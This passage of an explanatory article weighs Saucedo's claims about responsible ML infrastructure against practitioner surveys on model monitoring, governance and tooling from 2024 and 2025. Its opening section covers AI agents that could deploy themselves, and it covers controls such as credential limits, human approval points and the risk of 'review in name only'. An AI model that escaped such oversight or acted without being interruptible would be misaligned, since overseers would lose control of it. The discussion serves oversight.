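Another audience member asked what would happen if AI became autonomous enough to deploy itself. Saucedo said he looked at this from a "non-existential perspective". He found it hard to imagine a Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, repairing itself when half of organisations did not even monitor their models and companies did not understand what was going wrong. He expected automation to free scientists for higher-level work.

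This is a reasonable forecast of how quickly ordinary companies will adopt autonomous systems, but it is weak reassurance about safety. A company with poor monitoring can still give an agent permission to deploy software, and it will be slower to notice when the agent does something wrong.

The answer is weaker still for the leading AI laboratories. They have their most capable models before anyone else and can build their own deployment tools, so the average company's habits are a poor guide to how soon the laboratories' systems could run with little human help. Saucedo had seen early signs of this at Zalando, where colleagues had tried to automate research. He also played down the announcement of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, arguing that less powerful models would have found many of the same security flaws. Even if he is right, that does not settle what a laboratory should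 do when a model can carry out a whole project unattended.

The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety takes the possibility more seriously in its own work. In its ninth principle, it asks teams to test for deception and warns against high-risk systems that nobody can interrupt. It also offers KAOS, software for running agents. KAOS restricts an agent's credentials, budget and running time, requires human approval at set points, and keeps a record that people can replay.

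These controls apply the old argument to agents and have the same weakness. An approval step protects people only if the approver understands the request and is free to refuse it. The Institute recognises this danger in its first principle, calling it "review in name only".

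## What the practitioner surveys found, 2024 and 2025

Awesome Production Machine Learning shows which monitoring tools exist, but not how many teams use one. The Institute asked practitioners about this in two surveys. The answers matter for Saucedo's argument because, if responsible AI depends on infrastructure, hundreds of free tools don't help a company that hasn't installed any.

The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety collected 177 survey responses between 14 September 2024 and 15 January 2025, and 135 between 31 August and 1 December 2025. Respondents chose to take part, and many probably heard about the survey from the newsletter, where the Institute for Ethical Machine Learning asked readers to fill it in and share it with colleagues. Readers of a weekly newsletter on production machine learning are probably better equipped than most, so the results are a poor guide to how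 common a practice is across all organisations.

*The State of Production ML in 2024* (2024), from the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety, received between 81 and 170 answers per question. Its successor, *The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025), received between 64 and 135. Each percentage is a share of the people who answered that question.

### The main results

Respondents could choose several challenges, and monitoring came first in both years:

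| Challenge | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | 45% | 42% |
| Access to relevant training data | 32% | 37% |
| Building data and model pipelines | 32% | 34% |
| Inconsistent training and experimentation environments | 31% | 34% |
| Gaps in tools and support | 33% | 22% |
| Showing business value | 29% | 22% |
| Governance and domain risks | 17% | 21% |
| Lack of specialised engineers | 27% | 19% |
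| Security | 7% | 14% |

The next table covers tools and organisation. FastAPI and Flask are general-purpose web frameworks, which engineers use to write a small program that serves a model. Experiment tracking means recording the settings, data and results of each training run.

| Result | Share of | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitoring tool named (estimate) | All respondents | 49% | 42% |
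| Monitoring tool built in-house | People who named a monitoring tool | 52% | 41% |
| Evidently for monitoring | People who named a monitoring tool | 19% | 27% |
| FastAPI or Flask for serving | People who named a serving tool | 47% | 38% |
| Other in-house serving tool | People who named a serving tool | 16% | 12% |
| MLflow for experiment tracking | People who named a tracking tool | 48% | 66% |
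| Central machine learning platform or team | People who answered | 65% | 66% |
| AI risk and governance function | People who answered | 20% | 41% |
| AI inventory | People who answered | 17% | 21% |

The first row is an estimate because the Institute left blank answers out of its percentages. The published percentages for 2025 work out to whole numbers of people if 78 of the 135 respondents named a monitoring tool. Of those 78, 32 would have built their own and 21 would use Evidently. The same method gives about 90 of 177 for 2024. Some of the others may have skipped the question, and some may check their models by hand.

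### Where the infrastructure is missing

The results for experiment tracking are the most encouraging for Saucedo. MLflow, which the newsletter featured in its first issue, is now the dominant tracking tool. Only 3% of those who named a tracking tool in 2025 were using spreadsheets, down from 8%. More than 100 of the 135 respondents named a tool for recording how they train models, but about 78 named one for monitoring models in production.

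A shortage of monitoring tools is unlikely to be the main reason. The share of respondents who complained of gaps in tools fell by a third, while the share who found monitoring difficult hardly changed. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety concluded in its newsletter that the main difficulty was now making tools work together reliably, rather than the choice of tools.

Few respondents used the specialised tools on the list. NannyML, which could help a lender that doesn't yet know which borrowers defaulted, had about three users in the 2024 survey and two in 2025. No respondent mentioned Alibi Detect in either year. The most common answer in both years was a system the company had built itself. Such systems may contain these libraries, as one respondent's did in 2025, so actual use could be higher.

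In 2025, 41% of respondents reported an AI risk and governance function, but only 21% reported an AI inventory, so at least about half of those with a governance function had no inventory. This gap is the clearest support in the surveys for Saucedo's argument. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the wider field, in which more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies but the infrastructure is growing unevenly and more slowly than deployment.

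The surveys test only part of the argument, however. Neither report has results on tools for explainability, bias or privacy, although three of the Institute's eight principles concern these subjects. Just over 40% of respondents in each year had fewer than ten models in production, so the lack of a tool is not always a failure.

### How much changed in a year

The two surveys had different respondents, which makes it hard to tell real change from a change in who answered. The share of respondents using Amazon's cloud fell from 54% to 32%. Companies rarely move between cloud providers that quickly, so the second survey probably reached different companies. The share who gave their country as "USA" also fell, from 18% to 4%, and the share at organisations with at least 1,000 employees rose from 43% to 54%.

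Large organisations are more likely to have a governance team, so the 11-point rise in their share of respondents must explain some of the 21-point increase in governance functions. It would explain only 11 points even if every large organisation had such a function and no small one did. Some of the rest is probably real, although the respondents may have differed in other ways too.

The evidence that monitoring improved is much weaker. The share of respondents without a monitoring tool fell by an estimated 7 points, but even if the samples were random, chance alone could produce a difference of about 11 points with samples of this size. The small rise in AI inventories could easily be due to chance as well.

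Saucedo forecasts that by 2027 the median time to put a model into production will be under a month. In the surveys, 31% of respondents took less than a month in 2024 and 34% did in 2025. The median was between one and three months in both years.

### Why the published figures conflict

In the 2025 report, 42% of respondents chose monitoring as a challenge. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety gave the figure as 16% in the newsletter. Both can be right, because the first is a share of respondents and the second appears to be a share of all the answers selected.

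If ten practitioners tick 25 challenges in total and four of them tick monitoring, then 40% of the practitioners chose monitoring, but it accounts for 16% of the ticks (4 out of 25). In the real survey, respondents chose an average of about 2.6 challenges each, so the 42% who chose monitoring account for 16% of all the choices (42% divided by 2.6).

The figures for governance functions differ for the same reason. If the ten practitioners tick 23 boxes in total for the teams and functions they have, and four of them tick governance, that is 40% of the people but 17% of the ticks. The report gives the share of respondents, 41%. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety gave the share of ticks, 17%, in its newsletter, but wrongly described it as the share of organisations with a governance function. This makes such functions look less than half as common as they were among respondents.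 It made the same mistake with AI inventories (9% instead of 21%) and central platform teams (29% instead of 66%).

This doesn't explain every conflict. In the newsletter, monitoring rose by two points as a challenge, whereas the reports show a slight fall by either method. Security rose from 2% to 8% in the newsletter, but its share of the ticks, calculated from the reports, rose from about 3% to 5%.

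The Institute for Ethical Machine Learning reported in its newsletter that the share for Airflow, a tool that schedules data and training jobs, fell from 37% to "32% in 2024". In the reports, Airflow's share rose from 41% to 47%. The newsletter's wording suggests that somebody swapped the years. The remaining difference is probably because the newsletter's percentages were based on all respondents and the reports' percentages only on those who named a tool. That would also explain why the Institute first gave MLflow's share as 57%, while the figure in the final report was 66%.

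Published figures for the share without monitoring differ. While the 2025 survey was still open, the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety put it at about 40%, "+10%" on the year before. In his 2026 talk at PyCon DE, Saucedo said about 50%. The estimates from the final reports are 49% for 2024 and 42% for 2025, so the early figure was about right, but the share had fallen rather than risen. Saucedo's figure fits the 2024 survey. The latest estimate, about 42%, is the share of respondents who named no tool, not of organisations, since several respondents may work for the same one.

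### What other researchers found

For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries and found far more monitoring, with only 23% saying they did not monitor their live systems. They recruited 63 respondents through social media, mostly by direct message, and paid another 28 through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. More than three quarters of the respondents lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States.

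Much of the difference probably comes from the surveys asking different questions. Naveed and colleagues asked whether people monitored at all. The 77% who did include 19% who monitored by hand and 9% who relied on user feedback, so only about half had any automated monitoring. The Institute asked which tool people used, so an engineer who checks a sample of predictions every Monday might count as monitoring only in the Naveed survey. The Institute's 42% lies between that survey's 23% with no monitoring and 51% with no automated monitoring.

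In *Machine Learning & MLOps*, a 2024–2025 survey by DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, 58% of respondents did not monitor their models. The page gives no sample size. A quarter of respondents had no model in production, and so nothing to monitor. If all of them were among the 58%, about 44% of the rest did not monitor their models, which is close to the Institute's result. Monitoring was a challenge for 42%, the same share as in the Institute's 2025 survey, but more respondents cited the complexity of deployment (60%) and a lack of skills (50%).

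The two surveys differ most on central teams. Only 19% of DataTalks.Club's respondents had a central MLOps team, whereas 66% of the Institute's had a central machine learning platform or team. The questions were not identical, and the figures also depend heavily on who answered. Nearly half of the DataTalks.Club respondents worked in machine learning teams of one to five people, and small teams have less reason to set up a separate group to run their models.

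A third study, *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), describes what happens after a team has installed monitoring. It draws on seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. It cites the Institute's 2024 survey for the finding that 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tool or one built in-house. This agrees with the estimates above, which give about 76%, but it doesn't independently confirm the Institute's data because it comes from the same survey. It is unrelated to the 77% in the survey by Naveed and colleagues, which is the share who did monitor.

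All the teams in the focus groups collected measurements from their systems, but many still struggled to diagnose faults. In five of the seven sessions, participants had no systematic map of how data flowed through their systems and had to trace faults by hand. One team took about two weeks to trace a fault to a changed setting in the incoming data. Another found that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data for months. A participant in that session told Leest and colleagues, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", because other staff reported strange outputs before any alert went off.

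Better software would not fix all of these problems. Data often passed from one team to another, and faults went unnoticed during the handover. Some teams could not test whether their model's interventions worked, because regulation or business risk prevented them from withholding the interventions from a few customers. Saucedo's points about communication and accountability therefore apply even to teams that have the tools he recommends.

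Monitoring tools also create work. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, practitioners complained about false alarms, complicated setup and the difficulty of connecting monitors to existing systems, although only about a third of the sample answered that question. Few respondents in the survey monitored fairness, even though many considered it a priority. A company with a monitoring tool can therefore fail to notice that its loan model treats women worse if nobody decides to measure that.

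### Whether better infrastructure reduces harm

None of these surveys can show whether better infrastructure reduces harm. The Institute published no results on incidents, complaints or people who were treated wrongly because of a model. Naveed and colleagues did ask about problems in live systems. About three quarters of respondents who monitored their systems had run into problems, compared with fewer than half of those who did not, which at first seems to favour not monitoring.

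The most likely explanation is that monitoring reveals problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, or that teams start monitoring after something goes wrong. Either way, a count of reported problems would make careful companies look worse than careless ones. A better test would measure the effects on people. For example, researchers could audit a sample of refused loan applications at several lenders before and after some of them introduced monitoring, and compare how many refusals were mistakes.
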